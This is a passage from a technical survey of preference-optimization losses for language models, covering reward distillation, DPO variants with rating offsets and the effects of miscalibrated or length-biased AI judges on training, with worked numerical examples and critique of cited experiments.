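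Each reward model has its own optimal policy. Under that reward model, the policy's result equals β times the KL divergence KL(π_ref‖π), where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The optimal policy closest to the reference model therefore has the lowest result. Fisch and colleagues conclude that this policy solves the pessimistic problem.

The proof switches the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid only if the set also includes every weighted average of its reward models. With a few separate reward models, the conclusion can fail. Suppose one reward model scores A a point above B, another scores B a point above A, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability of either response lowers the expected reward under one of the two reward models. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the reference model, which isn't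 optimal for either reward model.

In practice, they minimize

(smallest distillation loss among the reward models) + γ · KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

For each batch, training uses the reward model whose score gaps the policy already matches best. The second term penalizes the policy for giving low probability to text that the reference model would generate. Apart from a constant, it is the ordinary supervised loss on responses sampled from the reference model, so it is easy to compute. Fisch and colleagues found that this term slowed the fall in probability of both the preferred and rejected responses.

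This loss is less conservative than the word "pessimistic" suggests, because it uses only the best-matching reward model and does not penalize the policy for disagreeing with the others. In the example with two opposed models, a small early lean toward A would make the loss fit the policy to the model that favors A, and only the KL penalty would limit the shift. With a single reward model, the KL penalty is also the only thing that makes the loss conservative.

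The choice of reward models also matters. If none of them is close to the true reward, taking the worst case among them gives no protection. If the set is too varied, at least one model will score almost any change as worse, and the exact pessimistic solution stays very close to the reference model.

### The length-bias experiment

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on preference data with a skewed relationship between length and preference. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences in TL;DR, then relabeled every pair with it so that they knew the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. From the relabeled data, they selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Every label still matched the oracle's preference, but the skewed selection could wrongly teach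 a policy that short summaries are good, or that long ones are.

All the policies started from the same fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, and the oracle scored their summaries. Single-model distillation used a reward model trained on the same skewed pairs as the policy. For the ensemble, Fisch and colleagues drew five subsets from each training set and trained a reward model on each. The longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the pairs in the five subsets, respectively.

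When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO by a statistically significant margin, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, single-model distillation did best and again significantly beat DPO and IPO. DPO with the KL penalty but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the results.

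Single-model distillation used the same information as DPO, because its reward model was trained on the same pairs. Its advantage must come from how the reward model generalizes and from the finite targets. The training schedule probably increased that advantage. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or just over five passes through the data, which is easily long enough for DPO to overfit its hard labels.

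The ensemble's success is harder to reproduce, because Fisch and colleagues knew which bias they had planted and built the reward models to differ in it. During training on data that favored short summaries, the policy most often matched reward models trained mostly on pairs that the longer summary won. These models had fairly little data. If longer summaries win only 20% of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which they win 80% can have at most about 7,500 pairs. A developer who suspects a length bias could copy this design, but it offers no obvious protection against a bias nobody has thought of. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run gave no gain in Fisch and colleagues' tests.

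Without a planted bias, the gains over DPO were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble policy beat the starting model on 65.8% of prompts, single-model distillation on 65.6%, and DPO on 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won and lost 48.2% each.

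## Combining a verdict with a score gap: offsets and rating terms

Reward distillation ignores the recorded verdict, which discards useful information when the verdict and the scores come from different sources. For example, if people compared two responses and a reward model scored them, each source can correct some of the other's errors. Several losses therefore keep the hard label and add the score gap. In the formulas below, the first response is the recorded winner and g is the score gap s₁ − s₂.

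### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the margin inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α f(g).

The function f increases with the score gap, and α sets the strength of the offset, so α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The motivation for the loss comes from adding random Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. DPO then maximizes σ(m), the probability that the winner's noisy reward is higher than the loser's. The offset version maximizes σ(m − Δ), the probability that it is higher by at least Δ.

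The loss keeps falling as the margin grows past the offset. The gradient weight, σ(Δ − m), is one half when the margin m equals the offset Δ. It shrinks as m grows further but never reaches zero, so a single pair has no finite optimum. If the offset is the score gap, a tied pair has an offset of zero and trains exactly as it does under DPO. Such an offset makes the margins of clear wins grow more, but it doesn't limit the margins of close calls.

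In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues instead use Δ = log g. The loss becomes log(1 + g·e^(−m)) and the weight becomes g/(g + e^m). A gap below 1 now gives a negative offset, and a near-tie has almost no influence. For every gap, the DPO weight is 0.50 at m = 0 and 0.05 at m = 3.

| Score gap g | Δ = g, m = 0 | Δ = g, m = 3 | Δ = log g, m = 0 | Δ = log g, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
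| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With the logarithm, the method behaves much like weighting, because the weight is roughly proportional to g once the margin is large.

In the first test, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on positive movie reviews, the task from the main rDPO experiment. The sentiment classifier's rewards were at most 0.5 for negative reviews and at least 1.5 for positive ones. The offset was therefore at most −0.69 for two reviews with the same sentiment, and between 0 and 0.69 for a positive and a negative review. They trained with both methods at 14 values of β and compared the frontiers of reward against KL divergence. The offset version supplied every point on the frontier with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500. Sweeping β matters because an offset can otherwise look better just by moving the policy further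 from the reference model.

In a second test, which aimed to reduce the toxicity of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, DPO had little effect with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut toxicity almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods had similar results.

On the movie reviews, policies trained with the logarithm of the score gap as the offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained with the raw gap needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Both did better than DPO overall. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving near-ties little influence, and less from using larger margins on clear wins.

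The results on summaries fit this explanation. The offset there was the logarithm of the difference between human ratings on a 7-point scale. These differences were at least 1, so no offset was negative and close pairs kept their full DPO weight. The offset version's win rates against DPO were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is clearly above 50%.

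Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid choosing a scale for the offset. A judge compares two labeled pairs and picks the one with the stronger preference. Training then uses the policy's margin on the weaker pair, clipped between zero and a maximum, as the offset for the stronger one, so the offset is already in the same units as m. On UltraFeedback, Chittepu and colleagues matched pairs at random and used the dataset's scores to decide which preference was stronger. The resulting policy wrote better responses than one trained with the raw score gap as the offset. Both methods used the same scores, so the difference comes from how they used them. Training took 1.24 times as long as DPO.

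A variant that compared every preference with two weaker ones predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline, but it produced worse responses than the random version. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that higher accuracy on weak preferences can reduce accuracy on strong ones, which matter more for writing.

### Margins that the policy sets itself

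SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and uses average log-probabilities per token, also has a fixed offset. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed offset with a separate offset γ for each pair. Its method, γ-PO, calculates γ from the policy's current reward gap and penalizes offsets that differ too much from each other. Pairs that the policy already separates well get a larger offset, which keeps their gradient strong for longer, while pairs that it barely separates get a smaller one. *AMaPO* (2025) also adds an adaptive margin to the preference loss.

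The table averages two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one from Arena-Hard. "Smoothed DPO" is DPO with uniform label smoothing, which Sun, Wu and colleagues call rDPO.

| Starting model | DPO | Smoothed DPO | γ-DPO | SimPO | γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
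| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

Dynamic offsets improved both losses on all four models and added less than 1% to training time. But on three of the four, uniform smoothing achieved most or all of the same gain over DPO. The results also provide little evidence that the method helps by handling label errors. On Mistral-7B, γ-SimPO's lead over SimPO fell from 2.1 points on the original labels to 1.4 points with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 points with 20% flipped.

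Sun, Wu and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing that is stronger on ambiguous pairs. Their derivation finds the smoothing rate at which the two losses have the same value, but training depends on the losses' gradients. Raising γ strengthens the push to widen a pair's margin, whereas smoothing weakens it. For a pair with a small positive margin and a below-average γ, their formula even gives a negative smoothing rate.

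These offsets use no judge scores, although the reward model ArmoRM had already scored every response to build the pairs. Using ArmoRM's score gaps as the offsets would have required no further scoring and tested whether an outside judge gives better offsets than the policy's own margins.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* reports gains from the opposite policy, amplifying the loss on pairs with small gaps. On TL;DR with a 7-billion-parameter model, its net win rate was about 5% higher than that of β-DPO, a method that adapts β to each batch, and the amplification accounted for most of the improvement. The amplification is mild, since the weight stays between 0.5 and 2 when the reward model agrees with the label. The results may conflict because people labeled TL;DR, while ArmoRM supplied both the scores and the labels for γ-PO.

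### RDPO: tilting the reference model

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive an offset from the RLHF problem. They add the rating s to the unknown reward r as a second reward, with a coefficient of β/β₁, and keep the usual penalty of β times the KL divergence. The optimal policy is then

π(y|x) ∝ [π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β₁)] · exp(r(x, y)/β).

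The part in brackets acts as a new reference model, tilted toward highly rated responses. Measuring the DPO margin from this tilted model gives the RDPO loss:

−log σ(m − (β/β₁)g).

This has the same form as DPO with a raw-gap offset and α = β/β₁, except that here g can be negative, which means the ratings contradict the verdict. The name is easy to confuse with rDPO, which corrects for noise, and R-DPO, which penalizes length.

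If β and β₁ are both 0.1 and the winner's rating is one point higher, the pair's weight starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5. This is because training starts from the original reference model, which has a smaller log-probability margin between winner and loser than the tilted reference model. The weight never reaches zero, so a single pair still has no finite optimum.

Across many similar pairs, the labels do set a limit. If the first response wins a share p of the comparisons, the average loss is lowest at

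m = log(p/(1 − p)) + (β/β₁)g.

With a true reward gap of 1, accurate labels give p = 0.73 and accurate ratings give g = 1, so the margin settles at 2, compared with 1 under DPO. The log-ratio gap is 20, which DPO would reach at β = 0.05. More generally, RDPO with accurate ratings leads to the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁). Lowering β₁ therefore gives the ratings more weight but also lets the policy move further from the reference model.

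RIPO, the version based on IPO, replaces the log loss with a squared loss that pulls m toward 0.5 + (β/β₁)g. This value is the distillation target scaled by β/β₁, plus a fixed bonus of 0.5 for the recorded winner, so it is finite for every pair.

### ML-RDPO: adding a rating term

ML-RDPO treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap. It assumes that the measurement follows a normal distribution with variance V around the true gap, and that its error is independent of the verdict's. The joint likelihood of the verdict and the rating gap is then a product, and its negative logarithm, leaving out a constant, is a sum:

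−log σ(m) + (g − m)²/(2V).

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distillation loss divided by 2V. The verdict pushes the margin up with a weight of at most 1, while the pull back toward g strengthens as m moves away from it. The two balance at

m = g + Vσ(−m).

For g = 1 and V = 1, this gives m ≈ 1.23, since σ(−1.23) is about 0.23. The verdict adds 0.23 to the margin the rating alone would give, and can never add more than V.

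| Variance V | Best m, rating gap 1 | Best m, rating gap −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 1 | 1.23 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.24 |

Setting V small means trusting the ratings, and a large V brings the loss close to DPO. When the rating contradicts the verdict, V determines which one sets the direction of training. Unlike RDPO, ML-RDPO also does not add the two signals together. If labels and ratings are both accurate and the true gap is 1, both terms are lowest on average at m = 1, whatever V is.

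The independence assumption fails on UltraFeedback, the dataset that Viano and colleagues use. Its verdicts come from the ratings, so they add no information once the rating gap is known.

### What the theory promises

Verdicts measure large reward gaps poorly, while a good rating shows them directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins 0.67% of comparisons when the gap is 5 and 0.25% when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart from verdicts alone takes about a thousand comparisons.

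The bounds in Viano and colleagues express this advantage. For DPO trained on N pairs, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times √(C · E_DPO). C is a coverage coefficient like the one in REBEL's bound, and E_DPO grows with R²e^(4R)/N, where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5, the exponential factor is about 485 million. For RDPO the bound is

√(C · min(E_DPO, E_rating)),

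where E_rating is the mean squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward gaps. Accurate ratings thus remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. As their error grows, the guarantee weakens until it is no better than DPO's.

To get this guarantee, a developer must set β₁ to β · E_rating/E_DPO, but neither error is known in practice. The bound also measures the shortfall at the lower KL coefficient, ββ₁/(β + β₁), so it does not compare RDPO and DPO on exactly the same problem.

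Collecting more pairs reduces E_DPO but not E_rating, because a biased judge makes the same errors on new pairs. The ML-RDPO bound replaces the exponential factor with R² + V. Assuming that rating errors average out to zero, this bound shrinks as N grows, so even noisy ratings eventually give an accurate policy. The assumption fails if the judge consistently overrates long answers, for example.

### Tests on Zephyr, Llama and Mistral

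Viano and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all three models and came second or third on AlpacaEval, where ML-RDPO was best for Zephyr and Mistral and RPO was best for Llama. DPO, IPO, SimPO and distillation, which each use only verdicts or only ratings, never had the highest win rate.

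They chose β₁ and V by trying five values of each on Zephyr, with β = 0.1. The untrained Zephyr model scored 15.1% on the same test.

| RDPO: β₁ | Win rate (%) | ML-RDPO: V | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 | 23.4 | 1/10 | 17.7 |
| 1/40 | 17.8 | 1/50 | 19.1 |
| 1/100 | 16.0 | 1/100 | 23.5 |
| 1/125 | 15.2 | 1/200 | 19.6 |

These win rates were presumably measured against GPT-4 again. Viano and colleagues say the opponent was the untrained model, but that model would score about 50% against itself. Standard errors are at most 1.5 points. The researchers selected the best values on AlpacaEval, which biases the Zephyr results on that benchmark upward. The Llama and Mistral results are less biased because those runs reused the values chosen for Zephyr.

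The settings that gave the ratings the least weight left the policy worse than it was before training. RDPO approaches DPO as β₁ grows, so plain DPO with these training settings was probably a weak baseline on Zephyr. DPO also kept β = 0.1 throughout, while RDPO at β₁ = 1/10 had an effective coefficient of 0.05. A DPO run at β = 0.05 would show how much of RDPO's gain comes from moving further from the reference policy.

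ML-RDPO scored higher than distillation, but this is weak evidence that adding the verdict helps. At V = 1/100, the verdict can raise the best margin by at most 0.01, so the two methods have almost exactly the same optimum. Their training also differed, since distillation used a tenth of the learning rate and a much smaller multiple of the squared loss.

RPO may also have been at a disadvantage. Viano and colleagues found it difficult to tune and attributed this to a non-smooth loss, but NVIDIA's version has the same smooth gradient as cDPO. Viano and colleagues write the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order from NVIDIA's. If they also trained it that way, the gradient weight would be σ(m)σ(−m)(g − m), which is close to zero at large margins even when the policy is far from its target.

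Ratings helped more on SmolLM2, a family of small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. RDPO's win rate against the starting model was above 90% at every size. RPO and RIPO did best at the smallest size, the three methods were about equal at 360 million parameters, and RDPO was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion. The best β₁ for the largest model was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for Zephyr. The theory does not explain why trust in the same ratings should depend on policy size. Perhaps the small models needed to move further from where they started.

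### Corrupted and missing ratings

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs and left the verdicts alone. Llama-3.1-8B trained with RDPO lost little performance at β₁ = 1/10 but deteriorated quickly at β₁ = 1/40. They also tested adding random noise to the ratings. On all three models, the two settings did about equally well with little noise, and β₁ = 1/10 did better with a lot.

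RDPO has this tolerance because its loss gives every pair a positive weight, so a bad rating can weaken the push toward the recorded winner but never reverse it. For a pair with a true rating gap of 2, the starting weight at β₁ = 1/10 is 0.88 with correct ratings and 0.12 if the ratings are swapped. At β₁ = 1/40, a swap reduces the weight to 0.0003, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. With the same swapped ratings, distillation and ML-RDPO at V = 1/100 would both train toward the wrong response.

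But the test is easier than most real cases, because the verdicts stayed correct. When one judge supplies both the verdict and the ratings, a misjudged pair has a wrong label and an offset that reinforces it. At β₁ = 1/10 and a gap of 2, the starting push toward the wrong response is 0.88, versus 0.5 under DPO. RDPO's protection against bad ratings therefore depends on verdicts from a separate source, such as human raters.

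Human verdicts often come without ratings, and ML-RDPO can use such pairs directly because its two terms are separate. A pair with no rating contributes only the DPO term, and a rated pair with no verdict contributes only the squared term. On Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings. RDPO needs a gap for every pair, so a developer would first have to fit a reward model to the rated pairs and use it to estimate the missing gaps.

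## What happens when the judge's confidence is wrong

A judge can pick the right winner but report the wrong confidence, or it can be confident about the wrong winner. The harm to the policy depends on the kind of error and on the loss. If people prefer the first response with probability p, the true log-odds are t = log(p/(1 − p)). Losses that use the judge's confidence as a target, such as cDPO and reward distillation, train the margin m toward the judge's log-odds j, so they reach the right margin only if j = t.

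### Confidence that is too high or too low on every pair

Suppose the judge's log-odds j equal kt for every pair, where t is the true log-odds. At k = 2, the judge's odds are the square of the true odds, so a true probability of 0.75 (3 to 1) becomes 0.9 (9 to 1). A k between 0 and 1 makes the judge underconfident.

The margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so a policy that reaches the target m = kt has a log-ratio gap of

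kt/β = t/(β/k).

Accurate labels would produce the same gap at a coefficient of β/k. With k = 2 and β = 0.1, the policy moves as far from the reference model as it would with accurate labels at β = 0.05. Setting β to 0.2 cancels the error. A developer who tunes β on held-out quality therefore corrects a uniform error even without knowing about it.

Temperature scaling with T = k has the same effect, so for these losses it can't produce a better policy than tuning β. It can still save time, because a β tuned for one calibrated judge should also work for another.

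For reward distillation, multiplying the judge's log-odds by k is equivalent to dividing β by k throughout training, apart from a constant factor in the loss. For cDPO, the equivalence holds only at the optimum. If the policy can't reach every target, an overconfident judge makes cDPO enforce the targets for clear wins less strongly relative to those for close calls. The equivalence fails for conservative IPO because its target is proportional to 2p̂ − 1. True probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 give targets in the ratio 1 to 4. At k = 2 the ratio becomes 1 to 2.5, and no choice of β restores the original ratio.

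GDPO uses confidence as a weight, so overconfidence makes the weights more equal. These are the gradient weights at the start of training:

| True probability | Judge's p̂ at k = 2 | GDPO, accurate judge | GDPO, k = 2 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

As k grows, every weight approaches 0.50 and GDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The developer loses the benefit of the soft labels but is no worse off than with hard ones, provided that β suits DPO. Underconfidence shrinks all the gradients, but a larger β or learning rate can offset this.

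A developer might also use the judge's average confidence to set the flip rate ε for rDPO. Overconfidence then makes ε too small, and underconfidence makes it too large. Overestimating ε is the riskier error for that loss.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this kind of error in a 27-billion-parameter judge. They asked it whether single answers to math problems were correct, then fitted a slope and an offset to its log-odds. The slope was 0.72, so the log-odds were about 1.4 times too large. The offset of −0.80 lowered every probability, but it would cancel if a developer used the difference between two answers' log-odds as a score gap. Tuning β could then correct the remaining scale error.

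### The right winner with a random strength

If the judge always picks the response most people prefer but its confidence is partly noise, the noise doesn't affect thresholded labels, because they don't use the confidence.

For example, two similar pairs might each have a true probability of 0.9, so t = 2.20. If the judge's log-odds are 2 too low on one and 2 too high on the other, it reports 0.55 and 0.985. A policy that fits each pair separately ends up with margins of 0.2 and 4.2 for equally strong preferences. A policy that learns one margin for both does better. cDPO averages the probabilities to 0.77, which gives a margin of 1.19, while the squared loss averages the log-odds and recovers 2.20.

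The result reverses when the errors average to zero in probability. If the judge outputs 0.81 and 0.99, cDPO settles at the correct 0.9, while the squared loss overshoots to a margin of 3.02. cDPO therefore suits vote shares from repeated verdicts, whose errors balance in this way, while reward distillation suits reward model scores with additive noise.

In GDPO, random confidence gives some pairs more weight than others for no reason, which wastes data. If the multiplier 2p̂ − 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the true preference, the average gradient is about as noisy as it would be with 75% of the pairs weighted equally. This loss is modest, and it is even smaller when the judge reports nearly the same confidence for every pair.

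### Confidence that follows length

A judge may also overrate one kind of response. Suppose that

j = t + bL,

where L is how many hundreds of tokens longer the first response is, and b is the bias per hundred tokens. If a policy fits these targets on enough pairs, it learns quality plus a bonus for length. At b = 0.1, the judge gives the longer of two equally good responses a probability of 0.62 when the difference is 500 tokens. That looks like a small bias, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the longer response's odds by e⁵, or about 148.

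Doubling β reduces the factor to 12 but also halves the effect of quality on the log-ratio gap. At every β, the policy trades quality for length at the judge's rate. Temperature scaling doesn't remove the bias either, because it divides t and bL by the same number. To remove it, a developer could estimate b by fitting the human labels with the length difference as a second input, then subtract bL from the judge's log-odds.

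Soft targets limit the harm from wrong judge confidence when two responses are tied. For the 500-token difference, cDPO stops widening the margin at 0.5, while DPO on thresholded labels keeps widening it.

Weighting by confidence makes the bias harder to see. Suppose two pairs both have t = 1 and the length bias is worth 0.8 in log-odds. In the first pair the better response is longer, so the judge's log-odds are 1.8 and p̂ = 0.86. In the second it is shorter, so the log-odds are 0.2 and p̂ = 0.55. Both verdicts are correct, but the first pair starts with seven times the GDPO weight of the second. A filter that keeps only pairs above 0.8 would drop the second pair. The remaining labels would all be correct, but they would still train the policy to prefer longer answers, much like the skewed training sets in Fisch and colleagues' length-bias experiment.

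A calibration test can miss this bias. Suppose a judge gives its favored response a probability of 0.7 in each of 200 pairs. In half of them, the favored response is longer and people prefer it 60% of the time. In the other half, it is shorter and people prefer it 80% of the time. Overall, people prefer the favored response 70% of the time, so the calibration error is zero. But the judge overrates the longer response by 0.1 in both halves, giving it 0.7 instead of 0.6 in the first and 0.3 instead of 0.2 in the second. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* makes the general point that calibration limits the judge's average error at each stated probability, but not how its errors correlate with the features a reward depends on.

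### Certainty about the wrong winner

The log-odds scale is steepest near 0 and 1, so small differences between extreme probabilities produce large differences in the target margin.

| Reported probability changes from | Change in probability | Change in target margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures errors in probability, while cDPO and reward distillation train the policy toward a log-ratio gap equal to the log-odds of the judge's confidence divided by β. A judge that reports 0.999 instead of 0.99 therefore adds at most 0.009 to its ECE, but at β = 0.1 it raises the target gap by 23.

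The worst case is a confident reversal. If 90% of people prefer the first response but the judge gives it 0.001, the target is −6.9 instead of 2.2. How far this one label shifts the policy depends on whether other pairs oppose it. Suppose the policy learns a single margin from ten similar pairs, nine of which have the correct label of 0.9:

| Label on the tenth pair | Margin under cDPO | Margin under squared loss |
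|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.001 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.00001 | 1.45 | 0.83 |

Under cDPO, extreme certainty makes a reversed label hardly more harmful, because one label can't move the average probability by more than its own share. Under the squared loss, the harm keeps growing with the judge's certainty. Under either loss, a policy that memorizes the tenth pair separately from the others moves toward that pair's extreme target. GDPO gives the reversed pair nearly full weight, as DPO does with any flipped label.

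Mukherjee and Sitaram found that their 50 judges' confidence was negatively related to being right on LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Weighting LLMBar pairs by confidence, or keeping only the most confident ones, would therefore make the labels worse. Confidence from probes on the judges' activations was much better at identifying the correct verdicts.

### Clipping

The simplest protection against extreme targets is to clip the probabilities, replacing anything above 1 − c with 1 − c and anything below c with c. At c = 0.05, no target margin exceeds 2.94 in either direction. Clipping changes the target for the reversal above from −6.9 to −2.94, which is still in the wrong direction. It also weakens a correct label of 0.99, lowering its target from 4.60 to 2.94.

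Clipping changes only the labels beyond its limit, while label smoothing also changes moderate ones. For example, smoothing with ε = 0.05 turns 0.999 into 0.95 and 0.7 into 0.68. But clipping, like the clamp in *Constitutional AI*, gives every label beyond the limit the same target.

A sensible upper limit for the soft label is the judge's actual accuracy on its most confident verdicts, which can vary widely within one dataset. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's specially trained judge gave an answer a probability above 0.9, the answer was correct 94% of the time on general knowledge and 87% on math, but only 74% on code. If the same rates held for preferences, the largest justified margin would be 2.75 for general knowledge and 1.05 for code, so a single limit would be too loose for code or too tight for general knowledge.

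Clipping matters much less under GDPO, where lowering a label from 0.999 to 0.95 changes the multiplier only from 0.998 to 0.9. For reward distillation, clipping the score gaps can make the targets contradict each other. Suppose A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 above C. A is then 4 above C, but a limit of 2.94 lowers the target for that gap to 2.94. The best fit to all three targets puts A only 1.65 above B, even though the target for that gap is still 2. Clipping the responses' individual scores instead would avoid the contradiction.

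### Training on the worst nearby probability

DPO-PRO, the worst-case method of Kim and colleagues, allows the judge's probability p̂ to be wrong by up to √(ρ p̂(1 − p̂)) and trains on whichever value in that range, limited to between 0 and 1, gives the policy the highest loss. Because the loss is linear in the probability, that value is always at one end of the range, and finding it takes almost no computation.

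The worst-case probability is always the one farthest from the policy's own probability. At ρ = 0.1, a judge's probability of 0.7 for the first response becomes 0.56 if the policy also favors that response and 0.84 if it favors the second. A policy that initially favors the first response therefore stops at σ(m) = 0.56, a margin of 0.22 instead of the 0.85 that the judge's original probability would give.

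For a label of 0.6, the two values are 0.45 and 0.75. Training lowers the margin if the policy favors the first response at all and raises it if the policy favors the second, so the margin settles at exactly zero. The same happens for every label between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Judge's p̂ | Worst value if the policy agrees | cDPO target margin | DPO-PRO target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
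| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 11.5 | 6.9 |

In the last row, the corrected target is still a log-ratio gap of 69 at β = 0.1, so in most training runs the soft label still acts like a hard one.

The zero target removes small biases on ties, such as the length bias that raised a tie to 0.62, but it also removes real majorities of 60%. Bias still affects the targets for clearer pairs. For the two pairs with t = 1 and a length bias of 0.8, the DPO-PRO target is 1.09 when the better response is longer and 0 when it is shorter.

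DPO-PRO can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong, and at first it slightly strengthens the error. Suppose the policy correctly favors the first response with m = 2, but the judge gives that response a probability of 0.01. DPO-PRO replaces 0.01 with the probability in its allowed range that most contradicts the policy, which is 0. The pair now has a hard label for the wrong response, and its weight changes from −0.87 to −0.88. Once training has made the policy favor the second response, DPO-PRO uses 0.04 instead of 0.01. The margin then settles at −3.1 instead of −4.6, so the policy still learns the wrong preference, but less strongly.

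Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A reward model supplied the true probabilities p, and they added noise by replacing each p with (1 − α)p + α(1 − p). GPT-4o-mini then compared the policies' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that allows for errors in the dataset as a whole.

| Method | Win rate, no noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
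|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO does better than the other methods only at α = 0.6, which is an odd test of robustness. That much noise makes every label favor the wrong response. A true probability of 0.9, for example, becomes 0.42. All the labels also fall between 0.4 and 0.6, where DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 has a target of zero. If training used these probabilities directly, the policy should have stayed close to its starting point. Its one-point lead over DPO would then mean only that learning nothing is better than learning reversed preferences. A score for the starting model would settle this, but Kim and colleagues' table doesn't include one.

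The second test is closer to how developers would use a judge's confidence. ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs a health program for mothers, can make only a limited number of service calls each week. A language model turns a priority such as "focus on young mothers" into a reward function, which determines who gets the calls. GPT-4o-mini judged each of 9,500 pairs of reward functions ten times, and the vote share became p̂. Human-designed reward functions provided an independent measure of the resulting call schedules.

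On that measure, every version of DPO-PRO beat DPO, and without added noise the score rose steadily with ρ. At ρ = 0.3, where labels between 0.26 and 0.74 have a target of zero, DPO-PRO scored 5,797 and DPO scored 5,465. Win rates from an AI judge were mixed. Two of the four versions beat DPO and two trailed it, one by 13.5% to 15.4% and the other by 1.2 points. Adding noise at α = 0.3 raised DPO's score to 5,707. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were already very noisy on this task and that more noise discouraged overfitting, which would also explain why a cautious loss did well.

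### Better labels and better policies

These derivations don't show how much label quality matters in real training. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small models to judge larger models' responses. They ran DPO on math problems with labels from the weak judge, from an oracle that knew the correct answers, and from an equal mixture of the two. With oracle labels, lower values of β always gave better results. With the weak judge's labels, low values made the policy worse, and only a suitably high β improved it.

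Raising β therefore protected against wrong labels, but it also kept the policy near the starting model, which had learned from faulty examples and needed large changes. When the judge is uniformly overconfident instead, raising β restores the right policy with no downside.

Losses designed for noisy labels did little to help. Over four rounds, each with new pairs from the current policy, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.1% with DPO, from 35.7% to 33.9% with rDPO and from 35.9% to 35.3% with cDPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors were systematic, while rDPO and cDPO assume random label flips. Using the same judge to choose better examples for supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 37.9%.

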